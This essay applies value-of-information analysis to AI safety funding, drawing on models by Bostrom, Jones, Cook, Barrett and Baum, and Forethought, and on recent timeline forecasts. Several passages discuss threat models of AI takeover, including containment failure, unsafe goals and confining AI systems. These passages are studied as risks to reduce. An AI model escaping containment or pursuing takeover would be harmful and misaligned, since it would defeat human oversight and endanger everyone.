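Discounting has such a large effect because most of the 1,400 years are far in the future. Risk aversion has a much smaller effect than in Jones's model. The two results don't conflict, because Bostrom applies risk aversion to years of life, at a mild value of 0.26 taken from health economics, while Jones applies it to consumption, at values of 1 to 3.

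The option to delay affects this decision much as the hedge affected the funder's. A risk just under 97 percent makes launching now better than never launching, but it may still be far too high if the planner can wait for safety research. During each year of waiting, about 2.5 percent of the people who might have lived to benefit die, but the launch becomes safer. Without discounting, if the risk falls by 10 percent a year, the loss and the gain balance when the risk reaches about 19 percent, and the planner should launch then. The starting risk affects only how long she waits, which is eight months if it was 20 percent and nearly 16 years if it was 99 percent. The risk she should accept depends on how fast safety research progresses. If the risk falls by only 1 percent a year, she should launch at about 69 percent, and if it halves every year, at about 3.4 percent.

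Bostrom expects safety progress to be fastest just after developers have a system ready to study, so in many of his scenarios the best plan is to reach that stage quickly and then pause for a few months to a few years. He also estimates the value of safety tests, using a version of his model in which the planner starts with equal probabilities on seven levels of risk from 1 to 99 percent. Across eight scenarios, the tests raise expected utility by between 0.06 and 3.58 percent. In one scenario, they lengthen the average wait from 3.9 years to 5.05 and lower the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. In another, they shorten the wait by two years and slightly raise the risk, because the planner can stop waiting once a system has passed often enough. Bostrom adds that the tests have this value only if the people in charge would delay launch after a failed test.

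All these figures count only people who are already alive. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that this perspective is correct or that he would endorse it all things considered. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, headed its summary of the paper with the words "so we should go for it", which is more than Bostrom claims.

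Adding future people to his first calculation can greatly lower the break-even risk. Suppose they would exist and live equally well without superintelligence, and a planner gives all of them together the weight of 1,400 years of life per person now alive. The loss from extinction then doubles, and the break-even risk falls from 97 percent to 49 percent. At ten times that weight, it falls to 9 percent. In Jones's growth model, the weight on future people cancelled out because AI improved their lives too. How much the weight matters depends on what future people would gain from AI, which we can't determine from either model.

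Bostrom's result also depends on what medicine could do without superintelligence. If ordinary research lowered death rates as much as superintelligence would, his formula would give a break-even risk of zero when life after launch is no better, and 50 percent when it is twice as good. He works out how such a breakthrough would lengthen the best delay but gives no probability for it.

### When people dispute the payoffs too

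Threshold analysis can make some arguments about probability unnecessary. Two funders who put the probability of short timelines at 0.45 and 0.9 disagree widely, but both are above the 0.385 threshold, so both should spend now if they have the same payoffs and no hedge. Jones's spending model gives a similar result. He cites a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent depending on the question. Someone who accepts his other baseline assumptions should favour spending on safety whether they put the risk at 10 percent, 1 percent or 0.5 percent. The amount still depends on the estimate, since halving the risk from 1 percent to 0.5 percent lowers the optimal share of GDP from 15.8 percent to 8.3 percent.

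In the growth model, the break-even of 1.7 percent a year lies in the middle of the range that Jones thinks plausible, so plausible values fall on both sides of it. In Bostrom's model, almost everyone's estimate of the risk is below the 97 percent threshold, but people no longer agree on the decision once they differ about discounting or future generations. A doctor can estimate the benefits and harms of a treatment from trials, but *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* still requires the user to supply the costs of each outcome. For AI there are no trials, and the payoffs include the value of a 1,400-year life and the loss of everyone who might ever be born. An argument about the probability of catastrophe can easily turn into an argument about these payoffs.

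People who agree on every fact can also differ in what they stand to gain and lose, and a forecast cannot remove that difference. Jones's formula implies that poor people should accept more risk than rich people for faster growth, and Bostrom expects old and sick people to prefer an earlier launch than young and healthy ones. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and that selfish actors should accept more. In SIEPR's *What point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise*, Jones worries that the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

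The payoffs may change along with the probability. Jones points out that AI powerful enough to transform living standards is also the AI most likely to be dangerous. News that AI is advancing quickly could therefore raise both the probability of catastrophe and the benefit of going ahead. The threshold would then rise along with the probability, and the decision might stay the same.

Thresholds are still useful despite this objection, because the formula depends only on the ratio of cost to benefit. People who disagree about the size of every payoff can therefore find the same threshold if they agree on that ratio. At a probability of 0.4, the funder should spend now if her loss from being wrong would be less than two thirds of her gain from being right. She may be able to judge that without knowing any payoff precisely.

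A forecast can sometimes lead people to the same action even when they also disagree about the ratio. Suppose a second funder also puts short timelines at 0.4 but thinks that saving would earn 12 points under long timelines instead of 9. Her threshold is 0.5, so she saves, while the first funder, whose threshold is 0.385, spends. The study that is right 80 percent of the time would move both funders' probabilities either above 0.5 or below 0.385. In either case they would agree on what to do, even if they still disagreed about how much saving would earn.

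## Which uncertainty matters: timelines, takeoff speed or alignment difficulty

So far the funder has been unsure only about timelines. She is probably also unsure how hard alignment is and how fast takeoff will be, and money she spends studying one of these questions cannot go to the others. To compare them, she can calculate the expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI), which is the VOI of learning one quantity exactly while the others stay uncertain.

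Let t stand for the timeline and h for how hard alignment is. The EVPPI of timelines is

EVPPI(t) = Σₜ p(t) maxₐ Σₕ p(h | t) u(a, t, h) − maxₐ Σₜ Σₕ p(t, h) u(a, t, h)

For each possible timeline, she averages each action's payoff over the levels of difficulty and picks the best action. Then she averages the payoffs of those best actions over timelines and subtracts the payoff she can expect without learning anything. The result, EVPPI, is never more than EVPI, because someone who knows everything can do at least as well as someone who knows only the timeline.

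### Why the largest uncertainty can be worth nothing

Suppose the funder has to choose between technical alignment research and governance work (work on laws and institutions). Timelines are equally likely to be short or long, alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and the two are independent. Using made-up values again, technical research is worth 10 if alignment is easy and 2 if it is hard, while governance work is worth 5 if alignment is easy and 6 if it is hard. Long timelines add 12 to the value of both options, perhaps because all work achieves more with more time.

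| Action | Short, easy | Short, hard | Long, easy | Long, hard | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 10 | 2 | 22 | 14 | 12 |
| Governance work | 5 | 6 | 17 | 18 | 11.5 |

Given her current beliefs, she should fund technical research. Timelines move its payoff 6 points above or below the average, and alignment difficulty moves it 4. The variances are 36 and 16, so timelines account for 36/52, or 69 percent, of the variance in the payoff. If she funded governance work instead, timelines would account for more than 99 percent.

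Yet the EVPPI of timelines is zero, because technical research would be better by half a point on average whether she learned that they were long or short. The EVPPI of difficulty is 2, because there is a 50 percent chance that she would learn alignment was hard, switch to governance work and gain 4 points. EVPI is also 2, so once she knows the difficulty, a timeline forecast would add no value.

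The 12 points have no effect on her choice because she gets them whichever action she takes. Only the difference between the two actions' payoffs matters. Technical research is ahead by 5 points if alignment is easy and behind by 4 if it is hard, whatever the timeline. An analyst who ranks uncertainties by their share of the variance in the outcome could therefore put them in exactly the wrong order. Ranking them by their share of the variance in the difference would be better but still unreliable. If technical research were ahead by 1 to 9 points depending on difficulty, the difference would vary a lot, but learning the difficulty would be worth nothing.

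### When timeline forecasts matter again

Long timelines might help one kind of work more than the other. Suppose governance work is useful only if timelines are long, because laws take years to pass and enforce. It then yields nothing if timelines are short, and 5 or 6 as before, plus the 12, if they are long, so its expected value falls to 8.75.

A timeline forecast alone is still worthless, because technical research remains half a point better on average when timelines are long. But governance work is now the better choice only if both timelines are long and alignment is hard. Learning the difficulty alone is worth 0.5 points, and learning both is worth 1, so a funder who already knows the difficulty would gain another 0.5 points from a timeline forecast. EVPPI values are not additive, and the value of each forecast can depend on the order in which she learns them.

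Suppose governance work is also worth twice as much when it works, 10 or 12, which brings its expected value back to 11.5. If she learns that timelines are long, she switches to governance work and gains 5 points on average, so the EVPPI of timelines rises to 2.5. This exceeds the EVPPI of difficulty, which is 2, and equals the EVPI.

Takeoff speed can be added in the same way. A new agency may depend more on takeoff being slow than on it being far off. Suppose takeoff is equally likely to be slow or fast, independently of the other uncertainties, and governance work is worth 10 or 12 if takeoff is slow and nothing if it is fast. Long timelines again add 12 to the value of both actions.

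| What governance work pays, apart from the 12 | EVPPI of timelines | EVPPI of difficulty | EVPPI of takeoff speed | EVPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or 6 in every case | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 or 6, only if timelines are long | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 or 12, only if timelines are long | 2.5 | 2 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 10 or 12, only if takeoff is slow | 0 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Her present plan, technical research, has the same payoffs in all four rows, so timelines always account for 69 percent of the variance, difficulty for 31 percent and takeoff speed for none. In the last row, takeoff speed is still the most valuable thing to learn, because it affects the action she would switch to.

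A timeline forecast can also be valuable as evidence about alignment difficulty. Alignment in the first row's example might instead have a 75 percent chance of being hard if timelines are short and a 25 percent chance if they are long, perhaps because developers who reach advanced AI sooner will understand their systems less well. If the funder then learned that timelines were short, it would switch to governance work and gain 1.75 points on average. The EVPPI of timelines rises from zero to almost 0.9, although timelines still add the same amount to both actions.

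Like EVPI, EVPPI can mislead a funder when one question is much harder to study than another. In the third row, a timeline study that is right 80 percent of the time is worth 1.4 points, while a difficulty study that is right 60 percent of the time is worth 0.2, a tenth of the EVPPI of difficulty. So the funder also has to consider how quickly anyone can learn how difficult alignment is.

### Fault trees and influence diagrams

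To do this calculation for real decisions, an analyst needs a model that connects the uncertainties to the actions. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2017) provides the structure of such a model, called ASI-PATH. It combines a fault tree, which shows the events and conditions that must combine to cause a disaster, with an influence diagram, which shows where people's decisions could affect them.

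At the top of the tree is a catastrophe caused by an artificial superintelligence, an AI much more intelligent than humans in every respect. It requires six conditions:

1. An AI can become superintelligent by repeatedly improving itself.
2. People build the initial AI that does so.
3. Attempts to contain it fail.
4. Its designers fail to give it safe goals.
5. It does not develop safe goals by itself.
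6. Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe ones.

The influence diagram adds five possible interventions: having boards review risky research, supporting safety research, enhancing human abilities, confining the AI, and using some AIs to restrain others.

The tree shows another way a large uncertainty can be irrelevant to a decision. If the six conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is the product of their probabilities. Reducing the probability of containment failure by a fifth then reduces the risk of catastrophe by a fifth, whatever the other five probabilities are. If a measure that does this costs the same as one that reduces the probability of unsafe goals by a tenth, a funder can choose between them without knowing whether superintelligence is possible. Whether it is possible would matter a great deal if she could spend the money on preventing nuclear war instead.

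Barrett and Baum also describe a case in which timing would affect the choice. If people build the first self-improving AI early, takeoff could be slower and the AI easier to contain, but its designers would have had less time to make its goals safe. A timeline forecast might therefore help someone choose between confinement and research on safe goals. ASI-PATH cannot provide an estimate of how much it would help, because Barrett and Baum considered many of the parameters too uncertain to quantify without much more research.

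A companion chapter, *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development* (Barrett and Baum, 2017), proposes using EVPI to judge research on AI risk but does not calculate it. The chapter describes the risk as a race in which safety measures have to arrive before superintelligence does. An analyst would therefore need a probability distribution for each arrival date, but the chapter found that models of when safety measures would be ready were less developed than models of when AI would arrive. A forecast of AI's arrival is hard to use without some idea of how long safety measures will take.

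### Barrett's calculation for asteroids and nuclear war

In *Value of GCR Information*, Barrett (2017) calculated a value of perfect information for global catastrophic risks (GCRs), though his example leaves out AI. Published estimates of the value of preventing a global catastrophe range from $10 billion to infinity, so he looked for a method that doesn't need such an estimate. In his method, the decision maker chooses the measure that reduces risk the most per dollar.

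Suppose the best measure before any research costs c and lowers the annual probability of catastrophe by r. After the research, the best measure costs c′ and lowers it by r′. If the research costs w, it is worth buying as long as r′ / (c′ + w) is at least r / c. The most she should pay is therefore

w = c × r′ / r − c′

Barrett averages this over many simulated draws of the uncertain quantities. The result is in dollars, but Barrett does not assign a dollar value to a life or to civilization.

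In his example, tracking asteroids and deflecting dangerous ones would cost $7.5 billion over 30 years and would help only against objects that telescopes can easily see. Storing a year's food for everyone would cost $1.8 trillion and would also help after a dark comet impact or a nuclear war.

| | Nuclear war included | Nuclear war left out |
|---|---|---|
| Measure that removes the most risk per dollar, on average | Storing food | Tracking asteroids |
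| Probability that it really is the more cost-effective one | 80% | 99.9% |
| Value of perfect information | $2 billion | $400 million |

Including nuclear war changes which measure looks best and makes the information five times as valuable. Barrett takes this as a reason to analyse several risks together. An analysis of AI uncertainties alone could similarly misjudge the best option and the value of information if the funder could also support work on pandemics or nuclear weapons.

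The $400 million figure is fragile. Perfect information has value only in draws where it would change the decision-maker's choice, so the whole $400 million must come from the 0.1 percent of draws in which storing food is better. Barrett ran 10,000 draws, so the figure depends on about ten of them, worth an average of around $400 billion each. The $2 billion figure is much better supported because it comes from about 2,000 draws worth an average of $10 billion each.

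Barrett also writes that research can have value even if it is expected to leave the best measure unchanged. If it were certain to do so, his equation would give it a value of zero. On average, the decision-maker's estimates of the measure's cost and effect would be the same after the research as before, so the research would bring no expected gain to cover its own cost.

Risk removed per dollar is also an incomplete guide to choosing between such different measures. By Barrett's averages, storing food removes about 600 times as much risk as tracking asteroids. A decision maker who dropped the food stockpile after learning that tracking was more cost-effective would save $1.8 trillion but leave most of the risk in place. Barrett suggests buying the most cost-effective measure first and then the next, until the budget runs out or the risk is low enough. The information may then change only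 the order in which the decision maker buys the measures.

### Mapping the disagreements

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes a larger attempt to connect the uncertainties about AI. The project started from Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's diagram of the main cruxes in the debate. A crux is a nearer-term question whose answer would change someone's forecast of a larger one. The researchers reviewed the literature, consulted experts and built a software model that can take probability estimates. Separate parts cover the routes to advanced AI, the speed of takeoff, the ways training can go wrong and the effects of safety research.

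One model therefore includes all three of the funder's uncertainties and the connections between them. *Modeling failure modes of high level machine intelligence*, which describes part of the model, identifies the main outputs as the ways advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. The researchers intend these outputs to guide decisions, and they planned to map the questions before asking experts for probabilities. A later project, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, aims to automate this kind of modelling.

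Calculating a VOI requires actions and payoffs as well as probabilities. Bostrom's estimate of the value of safety tests includes them, as does Tristan Cook's model of how fast a funder should spend, but each deals with one kind of decision. A map of cruxes without actions and payoffs can show how informative an answer would be, meaning how much it would change a forecast, but not its VOI. Some readers of takeoff forecasts argue that forecasters should test basic assumptions, such as whether AI can speed up its own progress through better software alone, before they refine any parameters. This criticism also concerns informativeness. Those assumptions may well determine most of the forecast, but whether they affect what a funder should do depends on her options.

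### Uncertainty about the probability of catastrophe

Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk* uses a survey to study how uncertain people are about each step towards catastrophe. The essay was an entry in a 2022 contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker. It applies a model by Joseph Carlsmith in which AI permanently disempowers humanity only if several conditions all hold, so the overall risk is the product of their probabilities.

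Bates asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk for these probabilities. Multiplying the average answers gave a risk of 18.7 percent. Bates then picked one person's answer at random for each condition, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. The risk was below 3 percent in about half of the draws and 50 percent or more in about 5 percent of them. One very low answer is enough to make the product tiny, and no high answer can make up for it, because a probability cannot be above 1.

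Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, and that funders should spend much more on finding out whether we do. The essay estimates that this information could be worth trillions of dollars, because protective measures might turn out to be unnecessary. It recommends studying whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take over, because the answers best separated the low-risk draws from the high-risk ones. But the model contains no actions or payoffs, so it too ranks questions only by how informative they are. In the online discussion of the essay, Bates agreed that acting on the results would require a completely different model.

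Several objections in that discussion affect any attempt to calculate VOI from such a survey. One concerns the essay's headline risk of 1.6 percent, which is a geometric mean of the odds across the draws. A decision maker needs the ordinary average, 9.65 percent, to calculate expected payoffs. The draws with a risk of 50 percent or more would put the overall probability at about 2.5 percent even if the risk in all the others were zero.

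The choice of average can matter more than learning the true risk. Suppose a precaution would remove the whole risk, but the funder considers its drawbacks as bad as a 3 percent chance of catastrophe. With an average risk of 9.65 percent, she should take the precaution, for an expected gain of 6.65 percentage points. If she used 1.6 percent instead, she would refuse it and lose that gain. Learning the true risk first would let her skip the precaution in about half the draws and save at most 3 points each time, so perfect information is worth no more than about 1.5 points.

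Another objection is that drawing each answer separately treats a person's answers as unrelated. One commenter imagined two people, one who gives each of six conditions a 10 percent probability and another who gives each 99 percent. Their overall estimates are one in a million and 94 percent, which average 47 percent. Mixing their answers at random gives an average of 2.6 percent, because most mixtures include several low answers. When Bates kept each respondent's answers together, the average risk in the survey rose from about 9.6 to 17.3 percent. The headline figure was also sensitive to extreme answers, rising to about 7 percent when Bates dropped the highest and lowest tenth.

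Other commenters questioned the chain of conditions. If AI could cause a catastrophe by several separate routes, a model that requires every condition to hold will underestimate the risk. Bates accepted that the structure was uncertain and had left it for later work. A follow-up essay allowed either catastrophe or a solution to alignment to come first, and the estimated risk fell by about a third.

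The most serious problem for VOI is that a spread of survey answers does not show how much anyone could learn. Suppose two people both put the risk at 50 percent. One thinks alignment is either easy or nearly hopeless but doesn't know which, so research could move her estimate close to 0 or 100 percent. The other thinks the outcome depends on accidents nobody can foresee, so no research would change her estimate. Their survey answers are the same, but the first might pay a great deal for a study of alignment difficulty, while the second should pay nothing.

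## What a better timeline forecast is worth to a funder

Tristan Cook's spending model, unlike Bates's survey, can be used to put a value on timeline forecasts. In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (2022), Cook considers a funder who must decide how fast to spend an endowment on AI safety. The funder is unsure which of two timeline models is right. The short model has a median date of 2027 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches people at most intellectual work, and the medium model has a median of 2039.

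### The spending model

The payoffs come from an earlier model. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, imagine that one funder controls all the money set aside for AI safety. Each year she can spend some of it on research and some on gaining influence over AI developers, and whatever she keeps earns a return. With their best guesses for the main parameters, her money M, her stock of research R and her stock of influence I change as follows:

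dM/dt = rM − x − y

dR/dt = x^0.3 − 0.03R

dI/dt = c × y^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25I

Here x and y are her annual spending on research and on influence. The return r starts at 20 percent a year and falls towards 8.5 percent. The exponent on x means that doubling a year's research spending produces only 1.23 times as much new research. Influence loses half its value in under three years, and c falls over time because more people compete for influence.

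Research and influence together determine how prepared she is. The probability Q that AGI goes well rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, which is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. She chooses her spending in every year to maximize

U = ∫ p(t) × Q(t) × e^(−dt) dt

where p(t) is her timeline forecast and d is a discount rate of 2 percent a year, mainly for other catastrophes that would make her work useless. U is therefore the probability that AGI goes well, with later successes counting somewhat less.

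The table gives the approximate share of the endowment that she should spend each year between 2022 and 2030.

| Median date for AGI | Success is easy | Medium | Success is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5% |

The best response to a timeline forecast also depends on how hard alignment is. Greater difficulty is a reason to spend faster if AGI is close, but to save if it is far off. Cook and Corlouer estimated that AI safety funders were spending at most 3 percent a year.

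The model in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* has about 40 parameters, and Cook wrote that he had spent "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". One of them, past growth in the money available, was estimated at 21 percent a year, but that included $17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed weeks after the paper came out. Without his money, growth would have been about 6 percent a year, and slower growth lowers the best rate of spending. A commenter in the paper's forum discussion thought the 2 percent discount rate far too high for risks other than AI, and a lower one would also favour saving. Cook and Corlouer think the model's biggest weakness is that it leaves out safety research by people the funder does not pay.

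### What knowing the timeline would add

Cook calculated the best spending schedule for each timeline model and how well each schedule would do if the other model were true. The table below gives U for medium difficulty, with an added last column for a funder who gives each model a probability of 0.5.

| Schedule | Short timelines true | Medium timelines true | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
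| Best for short timelines | 0.213 | 0.127 | 0.170 |
| Best for medium timelines | 0.178 | 0.172 | 0.175 |

A funder who was sure timelines were medium when they are actually short can raise U from 0.178 to 0.213 (20 percent) by changing her schedule. One who was sure they were short when they are actually medium can raise it from 0.127 to 0.172 (35 percent). Cook's summary instead gives 40 percent for the first case and 20 percent for the second. He may have swapped them, since his main text also finds larger gains for people who are wrongly confident in short timelines.

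Each of these percentages applies only if the funder turns out to be wrong, so none of them is a VOI. If she gives the two models even odds, she would follow the medium schedule and expect 0.175. If she could learn which model was true, she would expect 0.5 × 0.213 + 0.5 × 0.172 = 0.1925. Her EVPI is therefore at most 0.0175, or 10 percent of the 0.175 she can expect without the information.

Her EVPI is probably below 0.0175, because she can also choose a schedule between the two. If a compromise yielded 0.200 under short timelines and 0.165 under medium ones, it would be worth 0.1825 at even odds, and her EVPI would fall to 0.01. Cook did not publish the value of a compromise schedule for this case, so 0.0175 is only an upper bound.

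Perfect information is worth even less to a funder who is 95 percent sure of short timelines. She would gain 0.045 by learning that they were medium, but she gives that only a 5 percent chance, so the information is worth at most 0.00225 to her, about 1 percent of what she expects without it. Cook's view that timeline research has the greatest potential gains for people like her is true only from the point of view of someone who doubts her confidence.

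Cook recognizes that the value of a forecast depends on how much the funder expects her probability to move. In his example, someone puts short timelines at 0.6 and expects that further thought will leave her there with probability ¼, take her to 0.2 with probability ¼, or take her to 0.8 with probability ½. If she can choose only between the two schedules, she should follow the one for short timelines whenever her probability is above 0.5625. Only the move to 0.2 would make her switch. Switching would gain her 0.029, so further thought is worth a quarter of that, or about 4 percent of U.

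Cook found almost no gain when the funder's probability changed by less than 10 percentage points, and very little even when it moved between 0.4 and 0.6. This is the same effect as in Radner and Stiglitz's theorem, since the funder in Cook's model can adjust her spending by any small amount.

Cook repeated the exercise with a second model, in which a team either builds up its capacity or uses it up in a "crunch" of work that directly reduces risk. In this model, correcting a mistaken belief in medium timelines raises U from 0.113 to 0.134, and correcting a mistaken belief in short ones raises it from 0.148 to 0.217. Cook concludes that accurate timelines matter more in this model, and the second correction is larger. But if short and medium timelines are equally likely, EVPI is at most 0.0105, because a team that follows the medium schedule loses only 0.021 if timelines turn out to be short.

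### How much money that is

Cook and Corlouer also calculated how U depends on the size of the endowment, which they put at $4 billion. Adding 10 percent to the endowment raises U from 0.317 to 0.332. The 0.0175 ceiling for the first model is therefore worth about as much as an extra $400–500 million. The comparison is rough because their run starts from a higher U than any of Cook's examples. Still, a forecast that captured one hundredth of the ceiling would be worth several million dollars to a funder of this size.

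A funder would gain more by spending at the right rate to begin with. For medium difficulty, Cook and Corlouer estimate that the best schedule beats spending a steady 4 percent a year by about 15 percent if the median date is 2040, and by 39 percent if it is 2030. Actual spending was below the best rate under either of Cook's timeline models, so he advised funders to spend more whichever model they believed. A forecast could then only help them decide how much more to spend. He added that news of short timelines would be worth more than he estimated, because extra money does more good when everyone else is spending too little.

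That advice depends on the model as well as on the timelines. When Cook later allowed for uncertainty about nearly all the parameters, the best constant spending rate was only 4 to 6 percent a year, and he expected the gains from better timelines to be smaller too. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses another model, in which the best rate never exceeds 5 percent a year even if AGI is likely to come soon. In a model like that, a timeline forecast can change the funder's spending less.

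### Whether today's forecasts call for different actions

Forecasts have moved a lot since Cook wrote, sometimes in both directions within a year. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development in 2027. That December, the group revised its model to put autonomous coding in the 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*.

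In April 2026 the forecasts moved the other way. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. It defines this as AI so useful that a leading developer would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. One reason for the change was that the length of coding tasks AI systems could complete was doubling about every four months, faster than the forecasters had thought. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the timelines slightly again.

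The newest revision is larger. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecasts that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive during 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo had given only a 50 percent chance of one before 2029. The forecast changed after METR, which measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues warn that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors.

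In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam disputes the evidence behind such forecasts, arguing that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark and that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI managing much shorter tasks in real work. The length of task that AI could complete inside OpenAI with an 80 percent success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than the *AI 2027* scenario or METR's trend implied. Other forecasters expect a much later date. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives a median of 2038 for AI with transformative effects on the world. He cites Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch AI, whose median for the full automation of remote work is 2045.

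These forecasts concern different levels of capability, so their dates are not strictly comparable. But measured in years from when each was made, they span a wider range than the medians of Cook's two models, which were about 4 and 16 years away. In Cook and Corlouer's table, for medium difficulty, the gap between those medians is roughly the difference between spending 30 percent of an endowment each year and spending 10 percent. The forecasters therefore disagree enough to change how fast the funder should spend.

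The AI Futures Project's revisions to its forecast probably would not have changed the funder's spending much. In December 2025 its date for superintelligence was eight years away. Cook and Corlouer wrote when 2030 was also eight years away, and their best spending rate for a 2030 date was already about 30 percent. A funder who relied on the AI Futures Project alone would therefore have had reason to spend fast all year. Research on whether Naam's objection is right would be more useful to her than research on whether the date is 2027 or 2029, because it could move her from a 2027 forecast to one like Ord's.

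### Where her money would do the most good

Cook and Corlouer assume that money buys research on the same terms whenever a funder spends it. If money would do little good in the last year or two before AGI, even a reliable forecast of AGI in 2027 might not be a reason to spend faster. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It defines a strategy's leverage as its expected impact if one of these timelines is true, regardless of how probable that timeline is.

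People often argue that short timelines offer the most leverage because the risk of AI takeover is higher and fewer people are working to reduce it. Forethought agrees with both points but adds that longer timelines leave time to build up money, researchers and knowledge. They may also come with a slower takeoff, during which a funder could pay for AI systems to do safety research. But governments and other funders would be doing more by then, so fewer good opportunities might be left.

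Preventing a takeover is also worth more if the future that follows is better. The two researchers each estimated the probability of a very good future if there is no takeover. They did this by multiplying the chances of avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, having people with good enough values in charge, and avoiding later mistakes about values.

| Full automation of AI research by the end of | First researcher | Second researcher |
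|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

The first researcher's probabilities for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, but 2035 still comes out highest. Both researchers consider extreme concentration of power more likely in the 2027 case than in the 2035 case. By 2045, the greater influence of authoritarian governments, particularly China's, lowers the value again. The researchers put little weight on the exact numbers and say they could easily have ranked the dates differently on another day. Their estimates differ by a factor of three to five, but the ratio of the 2035 value to the 2027 value is similar, at 1.3 and 1.5.

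That ratio determines how probable 2027 must be before the funder should aim her money at it. Suppose she has to choose between 2027 and 2035, her money is useless if she picks the wrong year, and she could remove the same amount of takeover risk in either case. She should aim at 2027 only if she gives it a probability above 56 percent by the first researcher's numbers, or 61 percent by the second's. If her money could remove only half as much risk by 2027 as by 2035, the threshold rises to between 72 and 76 percent.

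Forethought thinks a funder's money would probably do less by 2027, because new projects and new researchers could not use tens of billions of dollars that quickly. It advises funders to concentrate on timelines closer to 2035. It advises people who already know the field and can start work at once to concentrate on shorter timelines, because what they offer would be scarce. Forethought tentatively favours 2045 for work on improving the future if no takeover happens. A forecast that persuades a researcher to change projects may therefore not change a funder's plans.

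This conflicts with Cook and Corlouer's result that the funder should usually spend fastest when timelines are short. They acknowledge that funders seem to lack good projects and people to assess them, but leave this out of their model. If their assumption about returns is wrong, the 0.213 that the fast schedule earns under short timelines is too high, and so is the value of learning that timelines are short.

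### Planning for every plausible date

Ord thinks planners should stop trying to settle whether timelines are short or long. His own 80 percent interval for transformative AI runs from 3 to 100 years. He argues that no one should be confident in a narrow range, because informed people disagree widely and such confidence would mean assuming that one's peers are very unlikely to be right. Many of the forecasters are also very uncertain. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's median for AI as good as top experts at nearly all intellectual tasks was 2030, but he gave a 28 percent chance that it would arrive in the American presidential term then under way, 35 percent in the next, 13 percent in the one after, and 24 percent later.

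Ord expects this uncertainty to last until transformative AI is almost here. If so, a timeline study could have a high EVPI but a low EVSI, because no study done now could settle much. He therefore recommends a portfolio that includes some hedging against early AI and projects that take five years or more to produce results. He thinks governments do too little hedging, while people who already work on AI safety may do too little long-term work, such as founding research fields or training students.

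His example of a slow project is a book, which needs about five years to have much effect. He gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving within that time, so the risk of being too late lowers the book's expected value by only 20 percent. Suppose a finished book would do twice as much good as the author's best quick project. Even without a better forecast, she should write the book, because its expected value is 1.6 times that of the quick project. With a perfect forecast, she would switch to the quick project one time in five, which would raise the expected value of her work from 1.6 to 1.8.

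Ord's calculation would come out very differently under the latest AI Futures forecast, because the book would probably come too late. He also notes that safety work may do more good now than later because so few people are doing it now, which counts against slow projects. He guesses that when the option someone would choose without considering AI timelines takes 5 to 10 years to produce results, it is still the best option about half the time once they are considered.

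### Short-range forecasts and plans that can change

A funder who reviews her spending every year gets a new forecast before each decision. Millner and Heyen (2017), in *Valuing predictability*, studied how much such a person gains from more accurate forecasts at different ranges, meaning how far ahead they look. In their model, she chooses an action X in each period and loses half the squared distance between X and the best action for that period. Changing X by Δ adds a loss of ½αΔ², so a larger α makes it harder for her to change plans. After each period she gets new forecasts for all future periods, with a fixed accuracy at each range.

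If a funder can easily change her plans, she gains most from more accurate forecasts one period ahead, because she can wait for them and then adjust. If her plans are hard to change, she has to prepare earlier, so the most valuable range is longer, though often still short. For example, a funder might review her plans annually, have a discount factor of 0.95, and be equally uncertain about every future year. With α = 3, which in their model means adjusting to less than 10 percent of the variation in the best action, their formula for small improvements in accuracy implies that she gains most from better forecasts three years ahead. Larger improvements favour short ranges even more, because a good short-range forecast partly replaces a long-range one.

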